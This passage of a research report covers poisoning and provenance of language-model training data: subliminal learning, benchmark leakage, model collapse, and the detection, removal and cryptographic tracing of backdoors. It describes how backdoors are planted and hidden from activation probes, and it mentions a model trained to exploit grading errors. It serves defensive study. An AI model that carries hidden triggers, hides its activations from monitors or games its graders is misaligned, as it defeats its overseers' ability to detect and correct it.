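A preference can pass through text more easily than a backdoor, because it may slightly influence everything the teacher model writes. Cloud and colleagues first described this transfer, called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a teacher to love a certain animal and had it continue 30,000 sequences of numbers. They discarded incorrectly formatted outputs, kept 10,000 sequences, and fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on them. The student then usually named that animal as its favourite more often than a control student did.

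The effect can be very large, but it is erratic. When the teacher favored Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students chose three of the animals less often after this training, and a model from the French company Mistral showed almost no effect. For one animal, the team trained a classifier to tell the teacher's sequences from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than chance, so inspecting the data would probably not have helped.

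Cloud and colleagues had found the effect only between models that started from the same weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it can also occur between different models, though it is much weaker. They trained many students under different settings and counted those that favoured the chosen animal more than every control student did:

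| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first three rows are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters, far smaller than any commercial chatbot. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues also observed the effect when they trained all of a model's weights, so LoRA is not necessary, although it could still make the effect stronger.

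Prose may pass on more of a model's preferences than numbers do. After training on short answers that Draganov and colleagues collected from a Gemma model, Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan as its favourite 96% of the time, while a newer Gemma model did so only 6% of the time. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a preference can pass even through faithful paraphrases of text that contradicts it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) finds subliminal learning in eight further tasks. In text summarisation, a preference for whales passed almost completely, but one for giraffes did not pass at all.

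In most of these experiments, one teacher wrote all of the student's training data, as can happen in a fine-tuning set. A web corpus mixes the output of many models with human writing, so most hidden preferences would probably fade, like Draganov and colleagues' poison.

### Leaked test questions

Benchmark questions are often public, and crawlers may collect them together with the answers. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the questions and gets the others right with probability *a*, its expected score is

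*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*.

If a tenth of a test's questions leaked into the training data, a model that would otherwise score 50% scores 55%, assuming it answers all the leaked questions correctly. Models of similar size trained on the same corpus may all gain about as much, so their ranking could still be correct even though their scores are too high. Developers search the corpus for passages that overlap with test questions and delete them, but Mansurov and colleagues point out that paraphrased questions escape this check.

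Distillation might pass benchmark answers from a teacher model to a student even if the student's training data contains no test questions. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers on questions from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, then trained students on the teachers' answers to unrelated everyday prompts. The students' average GPQA score rose from 26.25% to 31.06%. When students trained on number sequences instead, the average rose to 29.42%.

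The gains are too small to be convincing. The test set has 198 questions, so a gain of five points is about ten questions. Each question has four options, and the students started close to the 25% expected from guessing. The smallest student gained two points from the number sequences of a teacher that had not trained on GPQA, and got only three more answers right when the teacher had.

The clearest gain was on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the smallest student rose from 50.00% to 57.25%, while one with an ordinary teacher scored 49.23%. But the improved student's teacher had trained on separate practice questions, which is a legitimate way to learn a subject. Knowledge clearly can pass through unrelated text, but it is still uncertain whether leaked answers do so to any useful extent.

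### A nonsense phrase in scientific papers

Text that models write can return to the web and enter the next corpus. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" may have completed most of this circuit. It has no scientific meaning. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced its history, but some of the links are firmer than others:

| Step | Evidence | Status |
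|---|---|---|
| Software that digitised two papers from the 1950s joined words from neighbouring columns | The digitised pages contain the joined words | Documented |
| A translation error put the phrase into Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019 | The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot | Use documented, cause inferred |
| GPT-3 learned the phrase from Common Crawl | GPT-3 completed extracts from the old papers with it, while GPT-2 and BERT did not | Learning documented, source inferred |
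| Language models put it into newer papers | It became more common in the 2020s | Inferred |

The comparison between models is limited evidence because GPT-3 was over a hundred times the size of GPT-2. It may have memorised a rare phrase that was also in the smaller model's training data but that the smaller model didn't retain. Prompting a model with extracts from the original papers also strongly suggests the phrase, so the test shows that the model has learned the phrase but not that it would use it in a new paper. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1044* appropriately calls the contamination of training data "purported".

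In April 2025, Snoswell and colleagues counted 22 papers that contained the phrase. Investigators treat such oddities as a sign of paper mills, businesses that produce fake research for sale, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. A paper mill could copy the phrase from earlier papers without using a model. The first two Iranian papers appeared before GPT-3 existed, so models cannot have been the original cause.

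The fault persisted through several model generations. Snoswell and colleagues also found the phrase in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Filtering out every page that contains the phrase would also remove the articles that explain the mistake.

### Small Wikipedias and model collapse

In languages with little text online, a few people can write much of it. In 2020, readers discovered that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written a large part of the Scots Wikipedia. In 2025, Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* that the administrator of the Greenlandic Wikipedia had found that people who did not speak the language had written almost all of its articles, increasingly by machine translation. He eventually asked Wikipedia to close the edition.

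The faults in these editions are documented, and so is the use of Wikipedia in training corpora. It is plausible that these articles make models write worse Scots or Greenlandic, but this is inferred, and testing it would require training models with and without the articles. If it is true, models trained on bad translations would produce more of them, which volunteers could again post as articles.

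Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied a general version of this loop in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on human text, trained the next model on text the first one generated, and repeated the process. The models got worse with each generation and lost rare content first, a decline they call model collapse. The decline was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original data in every generation.

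A simplified example shows how rare content can be lost. Suppose only one document in a large corpus gives the opening year of the history society's bridge. A model learns the exact frequency of everything in the corpus and generates a new corpus of the same size. There is about a 1/*e*, or 37%, chance that the new corpus omits the year. If each new corpus replaces the last, the chance that the year is gone after ten generations is about 84%, and once gone it cannot come back. If developers keep the original document, the year never disappears.

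Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that replacement is the wrong assumption because new text mostly joins the old text on the web. They analysed linear regression, a much simpler kind of model than a neural network. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the first model's error. If the data accumulates, generation *i* supplies only one part in *i* of the total, and its noise adds 1/*i*² to the error. The sum

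1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …

never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times its first value. Their experiments with small language and image models agreed with this.

Real data therefore limits collapse if developers keep it and it makes up enough of the mix, but it does not remove particular false statements. A corpus that avoids collapse could still pass the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to every model trained on it.

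### Why some faults go unnoticed

The documented accidents are a biased sample because they include only faults that somebody could recognise. People found the nonsense phrase because it looked absurd to a chemist, the odd tokens because they made models behave strangely, and the abusive images because organisations already had lists of hashes to check against. A false but plausible date would not stand out in any of these ways. The interviews by Sambasivan and colleagues have the same bias, since developers could report only the cascades they had noticed.

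Because of this bias, known cases can't be used to estimate how many faults spread unnoticed. Laboratory experiments avoid the problem because the researchers know which faults they planted, and many of those faults fade. Rare-trigger backdoors mostly disappear in distillation on clean data, and hidden preferences weaken sharply when passed between unrelated models. Faults last longer when the next developer copies whatever contains them, such as the dataset, the token list or the weights. A later correction reaches those copies only if their owners apply it.

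## Can a poisoned model be recognised and repaired?

A developer who builds on someone else's model usually gets the weights but not the training data, so any search for poison has to start with the model itself. Benchmarks rarely reveal a backdoor, because a poisoned model answers much as a clean one would unless the prompt contains the trigger. If the trigger is one particular sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, it is one of 10<sup>15</sup> possible sequences, and a few thousand ordinary questions are very unlikely to include it.

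*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) confirmed on a large scale what Hu and colleagues had found for agents. Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and compared them with models fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. Average scores on four benchmarks differed by only about 2.5%. The largest change, up to 10%, was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders monitor this score. But some backdoors raised it and others lowered it, so a developer could detect the change only by comparing the model with a clean version of it, and a developer who had a clean version could use that instead.

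Belief manipulation is easier to test for because it needs no trigger. If a model always gives 1874 as the opening year of the history society's bridge, anyone who knows the right year can find the error by asking about the bridge.

### Searching for the trigger

Hughes and colleagues tested how well a defender can find a trigger by trial and error. They assumed the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as compliance with harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

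Their simplest method was a look-up. They added each of about 24,000 tokens in turn to some 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. This takes 3.6 million answers per combination, which is feasible, but the researchers had added the trigger to the token pool themselves and inserted each token at the position used in training. Trying every pair of tokens from the same pool would take 86 billion answers.

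A quicker search uses gradients to repeatedly swap tokens in an arbitrary string for ones that should make the unwanted behaviour more likely. It never found the planted trigger. Instead it found jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's refusals whether or not the model is poisoned. The look-up also returned many similar strings. In one model, the trigger ranked first, but this was uninformative because 97% of random tokens also changed a safety verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". In another, the trigger ranked 345th.

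Hughes and colleagues separated triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how strongly the input and the weights interact to produce a behaviour such as refusal. A trigger lowers this measure, apparently because it routes the computation around the refusal mechanism. When they kept only strings that lowered the measure by at least 20%, they removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

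A defender may be able to set off a backdoor without knowing the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones also drew harmful answers from two backdoored chat models. In one of the *ToxScreen* models, a backdoor trained on phrases for one US president was also activated by the names of two others. But some triggers are ideas, such as a statement about what year it is, rather than fixed strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind, assuming the defender already knew the harmful action. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

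Even if a string works as a trigger, that doesn't prove somebody planted it. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model develops by learning a wrong shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. Their paper, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, is the final report of a programme run by IARPA, an agency that funds research for US intelligence services. They judge that searching for triggers was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. Looking for statistical anomalies in the weights was faster, but worked best on small models that could be compared with others. They consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's largest language models.

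### Reading internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses these activations to predict whether the model is about to misbehave.

Reese and colleagues describe probes for spotting inputs that set off a backdoor, which they tested on 40 models. They ran inputs with and without the trigger through each model, averaged the activations of each group, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. An input whose activations lie further along this direction is more likely to have set off the backdoor. At the best layer, the probe ranked a random triggered input above a random harmless one 93.5% of the time on average. The figure was 99.8% when training had put the planted response directly after the trigger, and 86.5% when the response could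 come anywhere later.

These probes learned from examples that contained the trigger, so a defender would already have to know it. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this requirement. Using the backdoored models of Hubinger and colleagues, they built a probe from the activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a general question, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives their result as above 99% on the same measure, but warns that a backdoor trained against a known probe might evade it.

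Even a general probe reacts only when the trigger is present, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for confirming that one is safe before release. False alarms could be a problem during monitoring. If one request in a million contained a trigger and the probe wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real one.

An attacker who controls training can also try to hide a backdoor from this kind of inspection. Hughes and colleagues trained models to keep their activations on ordinary inputs close to those of a clean model. Backdoors that made answers negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the largest models, whose general abilities collapsed. Backdoors that stopped refusals worked 9% of the time instead of 39%. Someone who can only plant web pages could not use this method, because it changes the training procedure.

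### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that needs only the model's files. The defender doesn't have to know the trigger or the planted behaviour. The scanner relies on the tendency of models to memorise some of their training data, and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model the markers that normally come before a user's question, but no question, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples here, trigger included.
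2. It looks for strings that recur in the output.
3. It cuts these strings into short sequences of tokens, adds each to a few ordinary questions, and keeps the ten that best match three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the sequence, the output becomes more predictable, and the answers differ from the model's usual ones.
4. It tests the ten candidates on more prompts. It flags the model if any candidate makes the answers to different questions nearly identical, or at least doubles the rate of security flaws in the model's code.

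The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces one fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that produces insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. The 47 backdoored models also used only two different triggers among them. The results show that the method works across different models, but provide much less evidence that it works across different backdoors.

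The sign based on attention may depend on the type of model. Attention determines how much each token's processing draws on other tokens. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that attention concentrates on the trigger in BERT, an older kind of language model. In the models Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, however, processing of the other tokens in the prompt drew little on the trigger. In BERT, the pattern disappears when the input doesn't contain the trigger, so a defender needs a candidate trigger before checking for the pattern.

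The memorisation step may fail if the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor is triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. One of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The texts were only 30 tokens long and all came from one setting, so this did not test the full scanner.

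Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the scanner as one part of a broader defence. The scanner cannot check models that outsiders can access only through an online service, and it works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response.

### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one group plants a fault and another looks for it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues (2025) describe a blind audit at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting errors in the programs that grade its answers, partly through further pre-training on machine-written documents about such errors. Three of four teams discovered the hidden objective, and the fourth was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. The behaviour did not depend on a secret trigger, which probably made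 it easier to find than a backdoor.

The trading firm Jane Street set the public a harder task. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an account by a participant, zxsimon, reports that the firm planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. Participants had the full weights and could query the models for both answers and activations, which is more access than an auditor of a commercial chatbot would normally have. zxsimon first tried many different prompts but made little progress.

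### Backdoors from pre-training

In all the tests of searches, probes and the scanner, the researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning. That includes the 40 models in the IARPA probe study, although their round was named "LLM pretrain". The blind audit at Anthropic is a partial exception, since it involved further pre-training, but of an existing model.

Detection may be harder when the poison comes from web pages. The scanner first prompts the model for text in the chat format used in fine-tuning examples, but a poisoned page normally has no chat markers. The scanner would also probably miss the nonsense backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents. That backdoor makes the model output random tokens, which are less predictable than its normal output, whereas the scanner looks for output that is more predictable and similar across different questions.

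In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors from pre-training in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that switch language when the input contains a trigger. They copied activations from one run of a model into another to find which attention heads process the trigger. They compared the ten most important heads for the trigger with the ten most important for choosing the output language in normal use. The overlap they report corresponds to three to six shared heads, depending on the model.

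These backdoors therefore seem to reuse components that the model needs anyway. Bullwinkel and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that their fine-tuned models process a trigger somewhat separately from the rest of the prompt. Lasnier and colleagues think detectors could use this overlap, but because of it, removing the heads involved would probably damage the model's ordinary command of languages. Because they already knew the triggers, their study explains how such backdoors work but doesn't test whether a defender could find one.

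### From an answer back to the documents

If a tester does find a suspicious answer, data attribution tries to identify the training documents behind it. One method, influence functions, estimates how the answer's probability would change if a document had a little more weight in training:

influence ≈ *g*<sub>answer</sub><sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> *g*<sub>document</sub>

Each *g* is again a gradient. *H* is a matrix that describes how sharply the training error curves in each direction, so the formula gives more weight to directions in which the model can change without raising that error much. A large positive value suggests that the document pushed the model towards the answer.

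For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* has about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse and colleagues (2023) did so for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, but they still needed a gradient for every document they considered. Computing each gradient takes about as much computation as training on the document once, so checking a whole corpus would take roughly as much as pre-training.

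They reduced the computation partly by considering only documents that shared distinctive words with the question and answer. That would work for pages about the bridge, but not for the planted texts in *Winter Soldier*, which contain neither the secret prompt nor the secret response. The method also scores documents separately. If 250 pages teach the same rule, each may have little influence even though together they are decisive.

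OLMoTrace (Liu and colleagues, 2025), built for the Allen Institute for AI's own models, is much faster because it only matches words. It searches trillions of training tokens for long, unusual passages that also occur in the model's answer, and shows the matching documents within seconds. This speed depends on building and storing a sorted index of the whole corpus. If a model gave the bridge's opening year in the exact words of a forged page, OLMoTrace could find that page. It would miss a paraphrase, and Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer.

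Both methods require the developer to have kept the corpus, not just a list of web addresses. Someone who has only downloaded the weights can't use either, even if they have a suspicious answer to trace.

### Removing a backdoor from the weights

The easiest repair is to train the model further on clean data, but this usually weakens a backdoor slowly unless the data contains examples that contradict the planted behaviour. A developer who has found the trigger can create such examples by pairing it with normal answers. If the trigger is unknown, attempts at repair can make the problem worse. Hubinger and colleagues tried to repair their backdoored models by training them on prompts that had provoked the bad behaviour without the real trigger. The models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect.

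Targeted latent adversarial training alters the model's activations until the bad behaviour appears, then trains the model to behave well despite the alteration. It does not search for prompts that trigger the behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, this improved the removal of backdoors with unknown triggers in the models tested. The defender still has to know what kind of behaviour to train against.

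Pruning removes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor depends on only a few of them. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the success rate of backdoors that stopped refusals fell from about 21% to 10%. But the models' average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell by about a quarter. For backdoors that made answers negative, removing 90% of the network raised the success rate to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU scores fell to the level of guessing. A model this badly damaged may simply write text that the judging program classifies as negative.

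Unlearning aims to change the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen certain documents. A typical method trains the model to assign lower probability to those documents while training it normally on others. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several such methods on image classifiers and language models. They gave each method an exact list of the poisoned examples and a fairly generous amount of computing, but none reliably removed the poison's effects. One explanation they propose is that poison moves the weights in directions that clean data hardly affects, so further clean training doesn't move them back.

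In practice, a defender would rarely have a complete list of the poisoned examples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel et al., 2024) tested unlearning methods on image classifiers using only part of the list. Most methods worked only when most of the bad data had been identified, and so did retraining from scratch without the listed examples. The same problem would arise with text. If an attacker had planted 500 documents and the developer found half of them, the new model would still be trained on the other 250. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem.

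### Rollback and retraining

During training, developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. If a checkpoint dates from before the model first saw the poison, the developer can go back to it and continue with cleaned data. Suppose a model took ten weeks to train:

| Weeks | Stage | Data | Checkpoint at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Pre-training | Crawl A | 1 |
| 5–8 | Pre-training | Crawl B | 2 |
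| 9 | Mid-training | Best-scoring pages from both crawls | 3 |
| 10 | Post-training | Purchased conversations | 4 |

In week 20, a researcher reports that a group of websites had served poisoned pages. The developer checks its log and finds that these pages came from crawl B and were first used in training in week 5. Checkpoint 1 is therefore clean. The developer removes the pages from crawl B and from the mid-training set, which had reused some of them, and repeats six weeks of training. If the poison had been in the purchased conversations, the developer could have gone back to checkpoint 3 and repeated only one week.

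Without the log, the developer can't tell which checkpoint is clean. After finding the poisoned pages in the mid-training set, they might go back to checkpoint 2, which already contains the backdoor. They might also retrain from checkpoint 1 without cleaning the mid-training set, which would reintroduce the poison in week 9.

Rollback helps much less if the developer mixes all sources together from the start, as is common in pre-training. If 250 poisoned documents are spread randomly over eight weeks of training, the model trains on the first one after about five hours on average. A checkpoint from early in the fourth week would have been trained on about 100 of them, too few to install the nonsense backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But the developer would be guessing that the same limit applies to a different backdoor and model.

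Otherwise the developer has to retrain from the beginning. This is the most dependable repair, but it repeats the full cost of training and works only if the developer has found enough of the poison. The log needed can be small. For a run like *OPEN-1B*, the seed is enough if the developer has also kept the files and code.

### Limiting what a deployed model can do

An operator who can't rule out a backdoor can still limit the damage. Hu and colleagues consider this the more practical defence for agents, because an agent has to run a command to cause the harm they studied, whatever the trigger was. The operator can run the agent in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, and give it only the permissions its task requires. The operator can also allow only listed operations, ask a person to approve risky ones, or have a separate classifier check each command before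 it runs.

If the agent in the experiment could connect only to approved addresses, and the attacker's was not among them, it could not download the attacker's script even if the backdoor worked. Human approval would be less reliable, because a busy user might well approve a download during a setup task.

Such limits also make an agent less useful, since one that isn't allowed to install software can't set up a computer. And they do little to stop an agent from writing harmful text. A coding agent with permission to edit a program can add a subtle security flaw without exceeding its permissions, so somebody has to find the flaw by reviewing or testing the code.

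## What would cryptographic records of training data prove?

Developers rely on untampered records to roll back a model or trace a bad answer. But an employee or intruder who can edit a corpus can often edit an ordinary log of it too. Cryptographic records make such edits detectable, and some newer schemes are meant to show outsiders which data went into a model.

### Hashes, Merkle trees and signatures

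A cryptographic hash function always gives the same fingerprint, or digest, for the same file, and changing one character gives a completely different digest. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same digest under a modern hash function such as SHA-256. The older SHA-1, which Common Crawl uses, is weaker. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different files with the same SHA-1 digest. An author who prepared two versions of a page in advance might be able to swap them without changing the digest, but nobody has shown how to match the digest of an existing page that somebody else wrote.

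A Merkle tree combines many fingerprints into one. Suppose a corpus has four documents: the history society's page about its bridge, a recipe, a weather report and a football report. The developer hashes each document, joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair, then hashes the two results together. The last fingerprint is called the root. The table uses made-up fingerprints of four characters, where real SHA-256 ones have 64:

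| Fingerprint of | Original corpus | After someone changes 1847 to 1874 |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge page | 3f9a | c07d |
| Recipe | 81e2 | 81e2 |
| Weather report | 5bd4 | 5bd4 |
| Football report | e610 | e610 |
| Bridge page and recipe | 9c3b | 27f8 |
| Weather and football reports | 44a7 | 44a7 |
| Root | d15e | 6b92 |

Anyone who kept the old root can tell that something has changed. If they also kept the rest of the tree, they can find the altered document by following the differing fingerprints down from the root.

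The tree also lets a developer prove that a document is in the corpus without revealing the others. To prove it for the recipe, the developer hands over the recipe and two fingerprints, 3f9a and 44a7. The checker hashes the recipe to get 81e2, combines it with 3f9a to get 9c3b, and combines that with 44a7 to get d15e, the published root. Doubling the number of documents adds only one fingerprint to the proof. A corpus of a billion documents needs

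log<sub>2</sub>(1,000,000,000) ≈ 29.9,

so 30 fingerprints, or 960 bytes.

If the developer sorts the documents by fingerprint, the tree can also prove that a text is absent, by showing that the fingerprints that would come just before and after it are adjacent. This proof rules out only exact copies. A pirated book with one extra space has a different fingerprint, so a search for the original would not find it.

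To create a digital signature, the signer applies a secret key to a message and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature against the message (*Holding Secrets Accountable*, 2024). A developer who signs the root vouches for the whole corpus with one signature. Publishing the root before training prevents the developer from later substituting a different corpus without being noticed.

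### Five claims about training data

People often call data "verified" without specifying what somebody has verified. There are at least five possible claims, and they need different tools:

| Claim | Tool | What a checker still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has changed the file since collection | Hash recorded at collection | Whoever recorded the hash |
| A named party published the file | Digital signature | That the party kept its key secret, and that the key really belongs to it |
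| The developer applied these processing steps | Signed record of each step | Whoever ran the steps, or the maker of the hardware |
| The developer trained this model on this data | Proof of training | Depends on the scheme |
| The content is true | None | |

Hashing and signing treat 1847 and 1874 as equally good strings of characters, and a false statement with a valid signature is still false.

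### Use against known attacks

Hashes are best at detecting changes made to data after collection. An intruder who edits the stored bridge page could rebuild the hash tree to match, but could not change a root hash that the developer has already published elsewhere.

Hashes also stop split-view poisoning, in which the buyer of a lapsed domain swaps the image behind a listed address, but they reject harmless changes too. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 downloads of the CC-3M images with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A hash check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, most of which had probably only been resized, cropped or re-encoded.

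A perceptual hash tolerates small changes to an image, so using one would keep more of these images. Carlini and colleagues reject it as a defence because an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

Even exact hashes protect only the people who check them. PubFig and FaceScrub, another collection of celebrity faces, came with hashes from the start. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, and only one per dataset checked the hashes. The hash must also be older than the attack. LAION computed its hashes for LAION-5B about a year after releasing the list, so if someone had swapped an image in that year, the hash would match the swapped version.

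Hashes do not protect against text that was already malicious when a crawler saved it. A Wikipedia snapshot with a malicious edit made just before it was taken has a valid hash, as does a page with a planted comment. A hash check would even reject the corrected page. Carlini and colleagues note that Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare with. They suggest that developers could accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. That would hinder an attacker who bought a single domain, but the Pravda network has enough sites to pass a similar test for text.

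Signed web pages would have much the same weakness. They would help a developer tell the society's own page from an altered copy elsewhere. But if the society signs its page automatically, it also signs any comment a stranger has posted there. And a site owner who forwards crawlers to Poison Fountain would presumably sign the poisoned text too.

Another risk is that a dataset's maintainer, or someone who has broken into the maintainer's account, gives one user a different list from everyone else. Carlini and colleagues propose a public log of dataset versions, like the logs of the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. Users could then check that they all have the same version.

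### Credentials, descriptions and signed steps

Several standards combine hashes and signatures with a description of the data. The best known is content credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program attaches a signed statement to a file, recording what made the file, how it was edited, and a hash of its content. A valid credential supports a claim about the file's origin, but if someone photographs a forged document with a camera that attaches credentials, the photograph's credential will still be genuine.

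Credentials also fit poorly with how developers build text corpora. The hash covers the file as published, but developers extract only part of the file, so the text they keep no longer matches the hash. A developer would have to check the credential before extraction and store the result with the text. A missing credential means little, because most files never had one and anyone can remove one.

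Other standards mainly organise descriptions. Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons, is a machine-readable format for describing a dataset's licence, files and structure, and it can include the files' hashes. The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, has defined common fields for a dataset's source, history and permitted uses. SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for bills of materials, an idea borrowed from software security. A bill of materials lists a product's components, which for a model can include its datasets and parent models.

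These are forms that somebody fills in, and a signature shows who vouched for the entries, not whether they are right. Signing would not have corrected the wrong licences that Mahari and colleagues found. Nor can a reader tell from a signed bill of materials alone whether it omits a dataset.

Model signing applies the same method to weights. The developer hashes every file in a release and signs the list of hashes, so users can detect if a copy on a hosting site has been altered. If the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data, the signed weights will include any resulting backdoor.

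Lifecycle attestation covers the processing steps. In in-toto, a framework from software security, whoever runs a step signs a statement with the hashes of the program, its inputs and its outputs. If duplicate removal follows language filtering, for example, the hash of the filter's output should match the hash of the input to duplicate removal. A mismatch shows that a step is missing or that somebody changed the data in between. If a step always gives the same result, an auditor with the inputs can repeat it and compare hashes, but otherwise the auditor has to trust the operator's statement.

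Trusted hardware can partly replace that belief. A protected area of the processor signs a statement identifying the program it has loaded, so the auditor trusts the chip's maker instead. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, ran the software that selects training examples in such an area, which added 3% to 6% to the running time. The signed statements mainly covered the code and settings, while most of the training data and calculations stayed outside the protected area. Such statements can confirm that a filter ran, but the filter may still have missed poisoned data.

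### Showing an auditor how a model was trained

A proof of training has to show that the finished weights came from the stated data. *Holding Secrets Accountable* defines such a proof formally. The training procedure *T* is public, and the developer commits to the data *D*, the random choices *J* and the model *M*, for instance by publishing hashes of them. The verifier should accept the proof only if *M* = *T*(*D*, *J*).

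The obvious check is to repeat the training, but that costs as much as the original run, and small hardware differences prevent two runs from matching exactly. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a cheaper protocol. The developer gives an auditor the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, and the auditor relies on three checks:

1. **Fixed starting point and order.** The developer hashes every document, adds a short random number, and hashes everything together to get the seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single document would change the whole order, so the developer can't later invent another dataset that fits the same checkpoints.
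2. **Recent memories.** A model briefly predicts text it has just trained on better than similar unseen text. The auditor measures *M*(*d*, *W*) = (average error on unseen documents) − (error on document *d*) at each checkpoint *W*. The value should jump at the first checkpoint after the developer claims to have used *d*.
3. **Repeating short stretches.** Where the weights change by a suspicious amount between two checkpoints, the auditor repeats that part of the training.

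Fixing the starting weights closes a loophole described in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023). Otherwise, a developer could train on a private dataset first, then present the resulting weights as the starting point for training on approved data.

Choi and colleagues tested the protocol mainly on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. The new checks used 1% of the data and took 1.3% as much computing as the training, not counting any repeated stretches of training. The computing they need grows no faster than that needed for training, so this is probably the closest to practical use in pre-training among the proofs of training discussed here. However, Olmo 3's final mix is about 670 times as large as the data in this test, and the auditor would need hardware that can reproduce parts of the run.

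The protocol can't guarantee that it will catch every cheat. Choi and colleagues say it cannot detect an inserted backdoor, because it misses small additions of data. The smallest addition in their published test was 5% extra data between two checkpoints, or about 25 million tokens. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments totaled 420,000 tokens, less than one batch in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run.

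A more sensitive test would not solve the main problem, which is that an outsider's poison is usually part of the declared corpus. An honest developer would report the poisoned pages, and the auditor would correctly confirm that the model had trained on them.

The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists verifying that a developer did *not* use certain data as a problem for future research.

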